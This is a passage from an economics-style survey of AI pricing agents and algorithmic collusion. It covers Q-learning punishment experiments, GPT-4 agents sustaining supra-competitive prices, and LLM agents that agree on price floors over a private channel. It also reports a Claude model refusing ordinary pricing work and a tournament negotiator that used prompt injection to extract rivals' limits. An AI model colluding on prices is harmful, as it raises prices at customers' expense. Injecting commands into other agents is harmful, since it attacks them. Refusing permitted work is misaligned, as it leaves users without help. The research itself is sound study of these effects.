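High prices could still have come from agents that had never learned to make money, as Calvano and colleagues suspected of Waltman and Kaymak's agents. To test this, Calvano and colleagues removed the conditions that collusion needs. With a discount factor of 0.35, the index fell to 0.16. Agents with no memory also earned little more than the Nash profit. Some of the remaining profit above the Nash level arose because the list of prices did not include the exact Nash price. Rounding up to the next price on the list is enough to give an index of about 0.12. Oddly, the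 index rose slightly again at even lower discount factors, which Calvano and colleagues think is because the discount factor also changes how fast the agents learn.

They also calculated each agent's best response to its rival's final strategy. In about half the sessions, both agents were already playing it. Across all sessions, an agent that switched to its best response would have gained only 0.2% on average. A firm that audited such an agent would find almost nothing to improve, so the argument that firms would soon replace agents that charge high prices does not apply here.

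### Forcing one agent to cut its price

The most important evidence comes from a forced deviation. After the agents had settled, the experimenters overrode one of them for a single period and cut its price to the level that was most profitable in the short run. Both agents then followed the strategies they had learned.

When one agent cut its price, its rival cut its own in the next period. Both prices then climbed back, and in most cases the episode was over after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the agent that cut first ended up worse off than if it had not.

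In sessions where both agents had settled on a price of 1.78, one agent was forced to cut its price. Its rival then dropped to about 1.54 on average, whatever the size of the cut. The first agent moved to just above that level, raising its price if its cut had been large and lowering it further if the cut had been small. Both then returned to 1.78. The episode cost the first agent 3–4% of its discounted profit.

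The response to small price cuts is the most telling evidence. Both agents first went lower than the forced cut, whereas prices would have risen straight away if the agents were just drifting back to their usual levels. Ordinary short-run competition doesn't explain the response either, because a seller that cared only about this period's profit would answer a cut from 1.78 to 1.74 by charging about 1.59, and the rival charged 1.54. Responses were also harsher where profits were higher, with a correlation of 0.76 between the rival's price cut and the profit index across the combinations of α and β.

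The punishment was milder than in the textbook model, in which both sellers charge the Nash price forever after a cut. The agents never learned that strategy. Agents that experiment eventually cut their prices by accident, and the strategy would then keep them at low prices. In 92% of sessions, the agents returned to their usual prices from any starting pair of prices.

The agents' response to forced price cuts clearly meets the first condition of the strict definition of collusion, because it makes a cut unprofitable. The second condition, that punishing is in the punisher's own interest, holds only approximately. Very few strategies were optimal in every situation, including those the agents almost never reached, but the average loss across all situations was under 2%. Calvano and colleagues call this genuine tacit collusion, which seems a fair description of these agents in this market.

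### Sellers that move in turn

In Calvano and colleagues' game, both sellers choose prices simultaneously. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had Q-learning sellers take turns, with each setting its price while the other's stayed fixed. When there were few possible prices, the agents could learn to hold a constant high price in equilibrium. As the number of possible prices grew, they more often ended up in price cycles, but prices were still above the competitive level on average.

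In an Edgeworth cycle, two sellers undercut each other step by step until one gives up and jumps back to a high price. The other follows, and the undercutting starts again. This looks like fierce competition to a customer who only sees prices fall.

A 2019 draft by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues describes an early version of Klein's experiment. The profit index was about 0.5 with six possible prices, while profits were higher and price cycles much more common with 12 or 100. The draft also objects that when each seller is committed to its price for two periods, theory predicts profits above the one-shot level in any equilibrium, so high profits are less surprising than when sellers set prices simultaneously. Pricing software also rarely has to commit to a price for long. Klein's result is best read as a sign that Q-learning agents can also reach high prices when sellers take turns, and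 it adds less to the evidence on punishment.

### From trained agents to prompted ones

The main weakness of the Q-learning evidence is that the agents learn slowly. At the midpoint of Calvano and colleagues' range of settings, they needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years if a period lasts five minutes. Prices start to rise well before the agents settle, and a firm could run most of the training in simulation, but an agent that has learned to coordinate with one rival has to learn again with another. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm. Theirs is one of several objections that these results are artefacts of the method.

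LLM agents avoid this problem because the firm doesn't have to train them. Fish and colleagues tested whether these agents also reach high prices in the same two-seller market.

The researchers first looked for a model that could set prices competently without a rival. GPT-4 found nearly the best price within 100 periods in all three of its runs. None of the other four models did. One of them, Claude 2.1, stopped two of its three runs by declining to set prices, on the grounds that its advice might be used to take advantage of consumers.

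In the main experiment, each GPT-4 agent received a fresh prompt every period. It contained the cost per unit, a price above which no customer would buy, and a record of the last 100 periods, with both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profit. The prompt did not include the demand formula or the fact that a computer was setting the rival's prices. The agents could communicate only through prices.

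A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the agents also kept notes. Each period, before setting a price, the model wrote down its observations, plans and any insights, and the plans and insights went into the next period's prompt. In a separate test with a single seller, all 12 runs with notes reached the monopoly price, compared with 6 of 12 when the researchers erased the notes each period.

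### Two prompts, two price levels

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. Both stated that the top priority was to maximise the user's profit in the long run, and both told the agent to explore many strategies. They differed only in the last lines of the opening paragraph:

- The profit prompt repeated the goal and added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability".
- The undercutting prompt allowed risky or aggressive experiments and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

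The researchers ran each prompt 21 times for 300 periods, with both sellers using the same prompt, and analyzed the last 50 periods of each run. Both prompts produced prices above the Nash price of 1.473. The undercutting prompt led to an average price of 1.689, about halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices, and a profit index of about 0.55. The profit prompt led to substantially higher prices, which sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, and to joint profits close to the monopoly level.

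The prompts changed what the agents emphasised, but the undercutting prompt did not give its agents a useful fact that the others lacked. Fish and colleagues checked this by asking new agents whether charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales. Under both prompts, the answer was yes in 20 out of 20 cases.

A firm reading the profit prompt would have no reason to suspect that it leads to higher prices at customers' expense. Asking the model doesn't help either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not.

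A third prompt tested whether patience was responsible. It kept the undercutting prompt but changed the goal to say that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. In 12 runs, the average price was 1.685, almost exactly the same as before. Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that the high prices are robust, but the instruction is weak, because even an agent that values next period's profit at 99% of this period's prefers to receive profit sooner. In this market the monopoly price is sustainable at any discount factor above 0.393, so the theory predicts no change unless the agent discounts the future heavily. By contrast, when Keppo and colleagues told agents to take a short-term view, the agents priced at about the competitive level.

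Prompt wording also mattered in auctions. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, with the higher bidder paying its own bid. In the one-shot equilibrium, each bids the full value v and earns nothing. When the prompt mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, the agents earned an average of 0.115v each, at the auctioneer's expense. If both had bid almost nothing, each would have averaged 0.5v. When the prompt instead mentioned that higher bids win more often, they earned 0.006v. One sentence removed nearly all of the effect in auctions, which the undercutting prompt did not do for prices.

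Because GPT-4 is an old model, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit prompt in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, again in 21 runs. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. The average profit corresponds to an index of 0.43, well below that of GPT-4 agents given the same prompt. If both sellers had charged 1.79 throughout, the index would have been 0.89, so prices must have varied widely between runs, between sellers or over time. GPT-5.2 was worse at profiting from high prices, but it still priced above the Nash level. The same researchers have found this tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

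Other researchers have reported similar prices with other models. Neves and Bussmann, in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, for the Cerebro project of Brazil's competition authority. Their market has a simpler demand formula, with a Nash price of 6 and a monopoly price of 8. They report that prices stabilised above the competitive level even when the agents could not communicate. They also report that the outcome depended partly on whether the prompts were in English or Portuguese, a choice that a firm has even less reason to suspect of affecting prices than the wording of its prompts.

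### What the agents wrote about price wars

Fish and colleagues searched the agents' notes for the reason behind the high prices. They split all the plans from the main experiment into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt.

The text a model writes before it acts may not determine what it does. To test this, the researchers used a method they call implantation, which is impossible with human subjects. They reset a finished run to an earlier period, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence of their choosing, erased its insights, and let it set a price again. They then compared the new price with the original.

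The researchers implanted three sentences that warned against price wars. They tested each sentence on both agents in periods 2 to 13 of all 42 runs, for 3,024 observations. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, or between 4% and 5% of the margin at the monopoly price. Four sentences that recommended undercutting, with 4,032 observations, lowered prices by about the same amount.

| Implanted plan | All runs | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
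| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the rival | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

Each kind of sentence had more effect on the agents that were already less inclined to think that way. Fish and colleagues infer that the profit prompt makes an agent wary of price wars even when its notes don't mention them, which would explain why so few sentences in the notes mention price wars.

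Erasing the agent's notes does not by itself explain the price changes. Both treatments erased the notes in the same way, but prices rose in one and fell in the other, so the content of the new sentence must have mattered.

The effect is modest, though. With the undercutting prompt, prices averaged 0.216 above the Nash price, and a plain warning against price wars changed them by 0.058. The test also covers only the start of each run, before prices had settled. Wariness of price wars is probably one cause of the high prices, and Fish and colleagues don't claim it is more than that.

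An agent may also expect retaliation that would never come. If it believes its rival will start a price war, it keeps its price high whether or not the belief is correct. The implants changed what an agent had written, not what its rival charged, so they show how an agent acts on that expectation but not whether the rival would retaliate.

### Do the prices show punishment?

Fish and colleagues used the price data to estimate how an agent's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous period, leaving out the first 100 periods of each run. With the profit prompt, when the rival's price was 0.10 lower, the agent's next price was about 0.010 lower. With the undercutting prompt, it was about 0.002 lower, and the evidence for any response was weak. Prices were also more persistent with the profit prompt. About 48% of a change in an agent's own price carried over to the next period, compared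 with 28% with the undercutting prompt.

Fish and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with reward and punishment, especially for the prompt that led to higher prices. But a seller with no interest in the future would also produce this pattern, because when a rival cuts its price, the most profitable response for the current period is usually to cut as well. In this market, a short-sighted seller would lower its price by about 0.04 for every 0.10 that its rival's price fell, four times the response Fish and colleagues measured.

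The measured response also looks too small to deter price cuts. If a seller cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.662 for one period and its rival responds as estimated, the rival's price falls by 0.027 in the next period and then recovers, roughly halving the gap each period. The seller gains 0.074 from its cut and loses only about 0.026 afterwards, so the cut is profitable.

That does not prove that LLM agents fail to punish. The estimate averages over all ordinary price movements in these runs, and an agent that ignores a small change might respond strongly to a large one. Calvano and colleagues tested for punishment directly by forcing a price cut and observing the response. Fish and colleagues could reset their runs to any period, so they could have overridden one seller's price in the same way and observed how the rival responded.

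The experiments with Q-learning agents therefore show both high prices and that agents respond to price cuts in a way that makes the cuts unprofitable. The experiments with LLM agents told only to earn profit also show high prices, reached quickly and without communication, but punishment is only inferred from the agents' notes and a weak statistical pattern. This difference is important for what a competition authority should look for.

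### When the agents can talk

Fish and colleagues deliberately left prices as the only channel between agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents, run both with and without a private channel. All the agents had the same wholesale cost, and each was set to maximise its own profit.

In the first round with the private channel, one agent wrote to the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. Agreeing on prices with rivals is explicit collusion whether or not anyone enforces the agreement, so there is no need to infer punishment or intention. Nobody had asked the agents to collude, though whoever set up the game had given them the channel.

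Without a communication channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but matching prices alone are not enough to show it, because competing sellers with similar products and the same costs also end up charging the same price, just above cost. Whether the agents colluded depends on how far the matched price was above the wholesale cost and whether a seller would have ended up worse off by undercutting it.

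Anthropic's explanation is that agents built on the same model tend to act alike, so the rivalry between them can disappear. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, described in the same post, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. Acting alike makes it easier for agents to move together toward either high or low prices.

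The agent that warned against a price war in the first round also offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. Agents can divide a market instead of fixing its price, and they can do so without talking. Fish and colleagues cite work by Banchio and Mantegazza in which Q-learning agents bidding for several items came to divide the market and earned more than they would have by competing. A test for rivals matching or punishing each other's prices could miss this, because a seller alone in its niche can charge the monopoly price without any rival's price to respond to.

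## The case that high prices often arise without collusion

Two rival agents may both charge 1.78 because each would retaliate if the other cut its price. They may also charge it because neither has discovered that a cut would raise its profit, or because 1.78 is the most profitable price for each, given how the other's software works. A high price alone therefore does not show that the agents are enforcing it through the threat of retaliation.

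Sceptics draw two arguments from this. The first is that many of the high prices in simulations result from failures of learning, which better software would avoid. The second is that even well-designed agents can price above the Nash level without any agreement or threat. The problem should shrink as software improves if the first argument is right, but it may not if the second is.

### What Q-learning has to get right

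In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel directly critique the Q-learning results. They study the same algorithm with only two possible prices, which makes the problem small enough to analyse in detail.

Suppose the two prices are the Nash and monopoly prices of the two-seller game. Each seller earns 0.223 if both charge the Nash price and 0.337 if both charge the monopoly price. If they charge different prices, the cheaper seller earns 0.368 and the other 0.118. At first, both agents choose at random, so an agent earns 0.295 on average by charging the Nash price and 0.228 by charging the monopoly price, whatever happened the period before. The agents therefore start by learning to charge the Nash price in every situation.

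An agent that later tries the monopoly price alone earns 0.118 instead of 0.223, which makes that price look even worse. To hold a high price, both agents have to learn at roughly the same time to charge it after some histories and not after others. The update rule does not steer them toward this, so they depend on their random choices happening to coincide, and they make fewer random choices as learning goes on.

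Den Boer and his co-authors found that the agents were slow and often failed to reach a collusive equilibrium. Changing the algorithm's settings did not help. Many of the high prices in their simulations came from pairs of strategies that were not collusive equilibria.

They also object to measuring success by the profit agents earn once learning has ended, because a firm also cares about the profit its agent earns while learning. The agents in the original experiments took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, but their discount factor of 0.95 gives profit just 1,000 periods away a weight of less than 10⁻²².

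This is a good argument against worrying about Q-learning. Bichler and colleagues add that there is no evidence that firms commonly use it to set prices. For the same reason, the critique offers only limited reassurance about the software firms do use. *Artificial Collusion* itself concludes that someone could certainly build a pricing algorithm that performs well and learns to collude.

### Prices that an agent has stopped trying

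Other critics explain how agents can get stuck at high prices that no theory of collusion would predict. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) simulated two sellers of identical products. Each unit costs 2 to supply, buyers pay up to 10, and the agents' only objective is current profit. The Nash price is just above 2. Agents that learned only from the price they had charged settled far above it, while those that also calculated what every other price would have earned reached it quickly.

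The agents in this experiment started with estimates set too high, a method called optimistic initialisation. Every untried price looks attractive, so the agent tries it, and the estimate then falls toward what the price actually earned. The following sequence shows how this can go wrong:

1. Early on, an agent charges 7 while its rival charges 6. It sells nothing. After a few periods like this, its estimate for 7 is close to zero.
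2. Later, both agents happen to charge 8. They share the buyers and earn 3 each.
3. Charging 7 would now earn 5. But the agent's estimate for 7 dates from when the rival charged 6, and it changes only if the agent charges 7 again.
4. If 3 is higher than the estimates for all other prices, neither agent moves, and both stay at 8.

An agent that sees its rival charge 8 and knows how buyers choose can calculate that a price of 7 would have earned it 5, so it undercuts. Asker and colleagues point out that real sellers usually know something about how buyers choose. A shopkeeper, for example, knows that a lower price won't reduce sales. With that knowledge alone, an agent that sold half a unit at 8 can infer that it would have sold at least half a unit at 7.90, for a profit of at least 2.95, and can raise its old estimate for 7.90 if it was lower. Giving the agents only this knowledge of demand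 lowered prices far more than random experimentation did.

*Learning to Charge More* proves a related result for standard Q-learning, in which prices become fixed once the algorithms stop experimenting. The proof covers any number of firms and any finite list of prices, and gives a minimum probability that high prices emerge.

The same problem can occur in more complicated markets. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had agents operate batteries, buying and selling stored power. The agents knew only past market prices and their own payoffs, but they quickly learned to act as though they were colluding. In this market, holding back sales when power is expensive is the equivalent of charging a high price. If an agent tries selling more while its rivals are also experimenting, it can't tell how much of the resulting fall in price it caused. If it then stops exploring, it may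 never find out that selling more would earn it more. Abada and Lambin conclude that imperfect exploration could explain the result even if the agents are unsophisticated.

If so, better software should help. In simulations in *Collusion by mistake*, by Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, some more sophisticated algorithms exploited those that only seemed to collude. They argue that progress in algorithms may sometimes solve the problem people expect it to cause.

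### Estimates that move together

Agents can also fail to learn even if they never stop experimenting. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies Q-learning agents with no memory of past play. Two players each have two dollars and decide whether to invest them in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With g = 1.8, each ends with 3.60 if both invest and 2.00 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor ends with 1.80 and the other with 3.80. Each player always does better by keeping the money, but both do better if both invest than if neither does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

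Suppose both agents have been investing for a while, so each estimates that investing is worth about 3.60 per round. Now and then one of them randomly keeps its money and gets 3.80. Its estimate for keeping rises until it exceeds its estimate for investing, and the agent starts to keep its money every round. Its partner now gets only 1.80 from investing and soon stops too.

Both agents now get 2.00 per round. They keep their money almost every round, so their estimates for keeping fall fast. They invest only in occasional random trials, so their estimates for investing barely change and still mostly reflect the time when both invested. Soon both agents estimate that investing is better, and they return to it at about the same time. They again earn 3.60, which seems to confirm their estimates for investing.

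Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents experiment independently, but each agent's payoff depends on what both do, so their errors become correlated. The cycle could look like betrayal, retaliation and forgiveness, but the agents don't remember anything they could retaliate for.

The amount of experimentation determines whether coupling can last. Let ε be the share of rounds in which an agent chooses at random. For agents that start with identical estimates and learn in small steps, cooperation can persist only if

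ε < 1 − √((2 − g) / g)

The limit is 0.67 when g = 1.8 and 0.18 when g = 1.2. Both agents always end up keeping their money above this limit, while the outcome below it depends on their initial estimates. With g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, the formula for the lasting cycle implies that the agents prefer investing about 99% of the time.

Coupling disappears if the agents update all their estimates at the same speed. Banchio and Mantegazza also prove that coupling can sustain high prices in the market that Asker and colleagues simulated, and that it is one way bidding agents can come to divide a market.

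### The reply from Calvano and colleagues

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept in *Algorithmic collusion* that these failures occur. They call the result spurious collusion, as opposed to genuine collusion in the strict sense. They reply that spurious collusion comes mainly from optimistic initialisation, which they had not used in their own experiments.

To test this, they simulated a market like that of Asker and colleagues, with a cost of 1, a monopoly price of 2 and 15 possible prices. Agents without memory that started from optimistic estimates again settled on high prices. Other agents, which started from neutral estimates and explored at random, as in the 2020 experiments, almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.

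In the next experiment, the agents could remember the previous period's prices. With optimistic estimates, prices were high even when the agents gave almost no weight to the future, so the threat of punishment could not have been the reason. With random exploration, impatient agents priced competitively, while patient ones earned more than 80% of monopoly profit. This second result fits the theory of collusion, in which agents can sustain high prices only if they are patient.

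Calvano and colleagues also answer the other criticisms. They note that coupling requires limited random exploration. Agents that calculate what other prices would have earned need information about the market, so they do not learn entirely on their own. On speed, they cite work by Frick in which another kind of learning algorithm learned to collude much faster than Q-learning.

The reply shows that random exploration can teach an agent with 15 estimates to compete. It is less convincing for an agent with memory, which has 3,375 estimates to learn. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* reports that such an agent could rarely profit from cutting its price for one period, but would have earned 17.5% more on average by following the best long-run plan against its rival. The agents never tried these plans because, by the end of training, they had almost stopped visiting the situations in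 which the plans would be profitable.

Punishment and poor learning can also raise prices together. When Asker and colleagues made their agents patient and gave them memory, even agents that evaluated every price settled on prices above the Nash level, though well below those of agents that learned only from the price they charged. Some of this increase came from the prospect of lower profits after a price cut, but a comparison with agents that could not remember past prices indicated that much of it was unrelated to punishment.

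### Sellers that change prices at different speeds

Some high prices come from the timing of price changes, and better learning would not remove them. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Brown and MacKay model sellers whose software reprices at different speeds, such as one that updates its price once a day and a rival that updates every hour.

Suppose seller 1 sells 1 − p₁ + 0.5p₂ units, seller 2 sells 1 − p₂ + 0.5p₁, and neither has any costs. If both set prices at the same time, seller 1 maximises its profit, p₁(1 − p₁ + 0.5p₂), by charging p₁ = 0.5 + 0.25p₂. Seller 2 does the same, so both charge 0.667.

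Now suppose seller 1 is slow and seller 2 is fast. Whatever seller 1 charges, seller 2 soon responds with its most profitable price, p₂ = 0.5 + 0.25p₁. Seller 1 can anticipate that if it charges four cents more, seller 2 will charge one cent more, so seller 1 will lose fewer customers than if seller 2's price stayed fixed. Substituting seller 2's response into seller 1's profit gives p₁(1.25 − 0.875p₁), which is highest at p₁ = 0.714. Seller 2 then charges 0.679.

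| Timing | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both at the same moment | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Slow seller leads, fast seller follows | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.446 | 0.460 |
| One owner sets both prices | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Both sellers earn more when they move at different speeds. Together they gain 0.018, and their customers lose 0.039. The slow seller's price rises by only 7% here, but it rises more when the products are closer substitutes. It would rise by 34% if the 0.5 in the demand formula were 0.9.

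The fast seller's response discourages the slow one from cutting its price, much as punishment would. But the fast seller is only choosing the price that earns it the most at that moment. It doesn't sacrifice profit to hurt its rival, and the two have no agreed price to return to. High prices can arise this way even if neither seller cares about the future or makes a mistake.

The slow seller also has little reason to catch up, although each seller would prefer to be the fast one. If it bought equally fast software and both then set prices at the same time, its profit would fall from 0.446 to 0.444.

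### Price experiments that move together

Hansen, Misra and Pai showed in 2021 that prices can rise when sellers experiment with them at the same time. Each seller uses a bandit algorithm that picks the price with the highest plausible profit, adding a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* explains that because the algorithm makes no random choices, two identical copies can test the same prices at the same time and never collect data on what undercutting would earn.

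The same demand formula shows how this affects prices. Suppose both sellers charge 0.667, and one alone tries 0.80. Its sales drop from 0.667 to 0.533 and its profit falls from 0.444 to 0.427, so it learns not to raise its price. If both try 0.80 at once, each still sells 0.6 and earns 0.48. Each seller concludes that a higher price loses few sales, but it lost few only because the other seller raised its price too.

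If the two prices always move together, each seller's sales appear to follow 1 − 0.5p, and the most profitable price on that curve is 1, the monopoly price. More generally, if the sellers' price experiments have a correlation of r, neither seller sees a reason to change once both charge 1 / (1.5 − 0.5r), which is 0.667 when the experiments are uncorrelated and 0.80 when r is 0.5.

The sellers' software works as designed, and each copy would find the right price if its rival's price stayed fixed. But the design doesn't account for the rival, so the result could also count as a failure of learning. Anything that makes the two sellers less synchronized, such as different software or chance differences in their sales, should weaken the effect.

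### A theorem on high prices without threats

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues support their challenge to the prevailing view with a theorem about no-regret algorithms. An algorithm's regret is the extra profit it would have made by always charging the best single price, given what its rival charged. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that its average regret per period shrinks toward zero over time.

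The main model has two sellers with no costs and one unit of demand per period. They choose from evenly spaced prices that run from just above 0 up to 1. The seller with the lower price gets the whole sale, and the two split it if their prices are equal. Buyers will pay up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to 0. Each seller can observe how the other sets its prices.

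According to the theorem, prices stay high if one seller, the learner, uses any no-regret algorithm and the other, the optimiser, earns at least as much as it would by picking its price at random each period. Over a long enough game, both sellers' average profits and the average price then stay above a fixed fraction of the monopoly level, however close together the possible prices are.

Suppose the optimiser picks at random, with every price between 0 and 1 equally likely. A learner charging p makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 0.5, so a no-regret learner ends up charging 0.5 almost all the time and earns 0.25 per period. The optimiser sells only when its own price is below 0.5. This happens half the time, and its average price is then 0.25, so it earns 0.125 per period. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, whereas competition would have brought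 the price close to 0.

An optimiser that does better than this must also leave the learner with some profit. If the optimiser's average profit is c, it must charge c/2 or more at least a fraction c/2 of the time. The learner could then have earned at least c²/8 by always charging c/2, and the no-regret guarantee means it earns at least about that much.

The theorem guarantees only about 1% of the monopoly level, but in numerical calculations the optimiser's best fixed mix of prices led to an average price of about 0.74. This mix makes every price from about 0.36 to 0.98 equally profitable for the learner, and a slight adjustment to it leads the learner to choose prices near the top of that range.

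The optimiser cannot be punishing its rival, because it draws from the same mix of prices whatever the rival does. The learner responds to its rival only by moving toward whatever price earns it more. If the optimiser started to undercut it every period, the learner would lower its price too, which gives the optimiser a reason not to do so. If that counts as an implicit threat, then so does any seller's sensible response to a rival.

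Another theorem shows that neither seller has to be making a mistake. If the learner's algorithm has a slightly stronger no-regret property, the optimiser can choose a fixed mix of prices such that neither seller could gain much by switching to any other algorithm. The optimiser is in much the same position as the slow seller, because its prices don't react to its rival's, while the rival adapts to them.

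The result depends on assumptions about the buyers and the algorithms. Buyers in the model never leave the market as long as the price is 1 or less. A related model, in which the more expensive seller keeps some customers, gives similar results only if buyers are sensitive enough to price. If both sellers use common no-regret algorithms that follow whichever price has done best so far, prices fall to the competitive level. The theorem shows that high prices are possible without threats or mistakes, but not that they are likely.

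### A market with both punishment and biased learning

Either punishment or poor learning can lead agents to trade cautiously in the same kind of market, depending on conditions. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a working paper by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, simulates trading agents that know something about an asset's value that other traders do not. Large orders move the price against these agents, so they earn more jointly if all of them trade cautiously. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers find automated financial traders will collude with each other* calls the paper's two routes to this outcome "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". In the first, when there is little random trading by others, agents learn to punish a rival that trades too aggressively. In the second, which replaces the first when there is more random trading, the agents learn badly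 in the same way.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, describe the second route as an over-pruning bias, in which agents abandon aggressive orders after bad luck makes them look unprofitable. Suppose two agents in their market know that an asset is worth 1.41 more than others expect, and that each unit ordered moves the price by 0.47. If both order 0.75 units, the level that maximises their joint profit, each earns 0.53 on average. If one orders 1 unit instead, it earns 0.59. But random orders from other traders typically shift the profit on that larger order by about 0.47 in either direction, eight times the gain from ordering more.

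An unlucky trial can therefore make the larger order look much worse than it is. The agent then stops placing that order and never corrects its estimate. After a lucky trial, the agent keeps placing the large order and soon learns its true value. Bad luck affects large orders more than small ones, so the agents gradually come to trade more cautiously.

Tran and Yu tested Q-learning traders in such a market. With ordinary levels of random trading, the agents traded so cautiously that they ended up 86% of the way from competitive to cartel-like trading. When the experimenters forced one agent to trade more aggressively, it profited and its rival did not react. Short-sighted agents, which punishment could not deter, traded even more cautiously. With a tenth as much random trading, the rival did react, but too weakly to make the aggressive trade unprofitable. These tests clearly support the biased-learning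 account but give only limited support to the punishment account.

### What bans on agreements and threats would miss

The remedy for high prices depends on their cause, even though customers pay the same in each case. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), US law has relied on banning backroom deals for more than a century, but the sellers in these examples have made no such deals. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* considers the possibility of going further and banning software that threatens rivals. Such a ban would not affect an agent without memory, a slow seller or a seller that picks from a fixed mix of prices.

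A firm may prefer to leave learning failures in its pricing software uncorrected, even though they cost it money, if it expects its rival to catch up. In the market with a cost of 2, the first agent to discover that it can undercut 8 with 7 earns 5 instead of 3. But once its rival also learns to undercut, both prices end up near 2 and both sellers earn almost nothing.

Outsiders can improve how the agents learn when firms won't. Abada and Lambin find that a regulator may lower prices by intervening while the agents learn. Banchio and Mantegazza show that an auctioneer can break the coupling by giving bidders enough feedback to judge how the bids they did not make would have done.

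None of this would help against the slow and fast sellers, which have nothing left to learn. A rule requiring both to set their prices at the same time would bring them back to 0.667 without anyone having to prove collusion.

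## Does changing stance pay in bargaining and in sharing resources?

In experiments, an agent able to change its stance has sometimes found gains that a rigid one misses, sometimes been exploited by the other side, and sometimes done well together with the other side at an outsider's expense. People who favour cooperative agents predict the first outcome, while critics expect one of the other two.

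Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent are negotiating over a machine. With standard delivery, the machine is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 60. Fast delivery is worth another 30 to the buyer and costs the seller another 10. If the agents negotiate only the price and keep standard delivery, they have 40 to divide, whatever price they settle on. If they also agree on fast delivery, they have 60.

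As in the workshop's case, candour has a drawback. If the buyer's agent admits that speed is worth 30, the seller's agent can charge 29 for it. It is safer to ask for two quotes, one for each delivery date, and pick the better one. The buyer's agent then cooperates on what goes into the deal while still competing on price.

### Warm agents and dominant agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament modelled on Axelrod's. The 253 entrants wrote prompts for negotiating agents, all running on the small model GPT-4o-mini, and every agent faced every other. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations, or more than 180,000 in the later journal version, according to MIT Sloan. One of the three final scenarios was about the price of a chair. The other two, between a landlord and a tenant and between a recruiter and a job candidate, covered several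 issues, so the agents could trade a concession on one for a gain on another.

Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and attention to the other side's needs) and for dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interest). A prompt could score high on both. The table gives the results for the negotiations over several issues.

| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
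| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals reached | More | No significant difference |
| Own points, counting failed negotiations | More | No significant difference |
| Total value created, counting failed negotiations | More | No significant difference |
| Own points when there was a deal | Fewer | More |
| Total value created when there was a deal | No significant difference | Less |

Warmer agents earned less per deal, but they didn't necessarily concede more. They may have closed difficult, less valuable deals that colder agents failed to close. Suppose a cold agent closes 5 of 10 negotiations and earns 10 points in each. A warm agent closes the same 5 on the same terms, plus 3 difficult ones that earn it 4 points each. The warm agent earns more in total (62 points instead of 50) but less per deal (7.75 instead of 10). Comparing agents only on the deals they reached cannot separate this effect from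 real concessions.

The tournament did not test whether an agent should be warm until a deal is in sight and then turn tough, because each agent kept the same prompt throughout. The entrants also chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues looked for an extra benefit from combining warmth with dominance and found none. They leave shifting between the two to future work.

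The best all-round agent combined cooperation and competition differently, by preparing. Before negotiating, it worked out its own priorities, its price limits and what the other side probably wanted, and its prompt included safeguards to keep this analysis private. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, the 93rd for value claimed and the 97th for the impression it left on its counterparts.

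The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in ordinary messages to make other agents reveal what they would accept. Its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4% of all agents. A poor rating does little harm when the two sides never meet again, as in this tournament, but the workshop's supplier has to deal with the workshop again next month. The critics are right that an open agent can lose badly, but the cause here was a technical weakness rather than a generous stance.

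### A week of trading real goods

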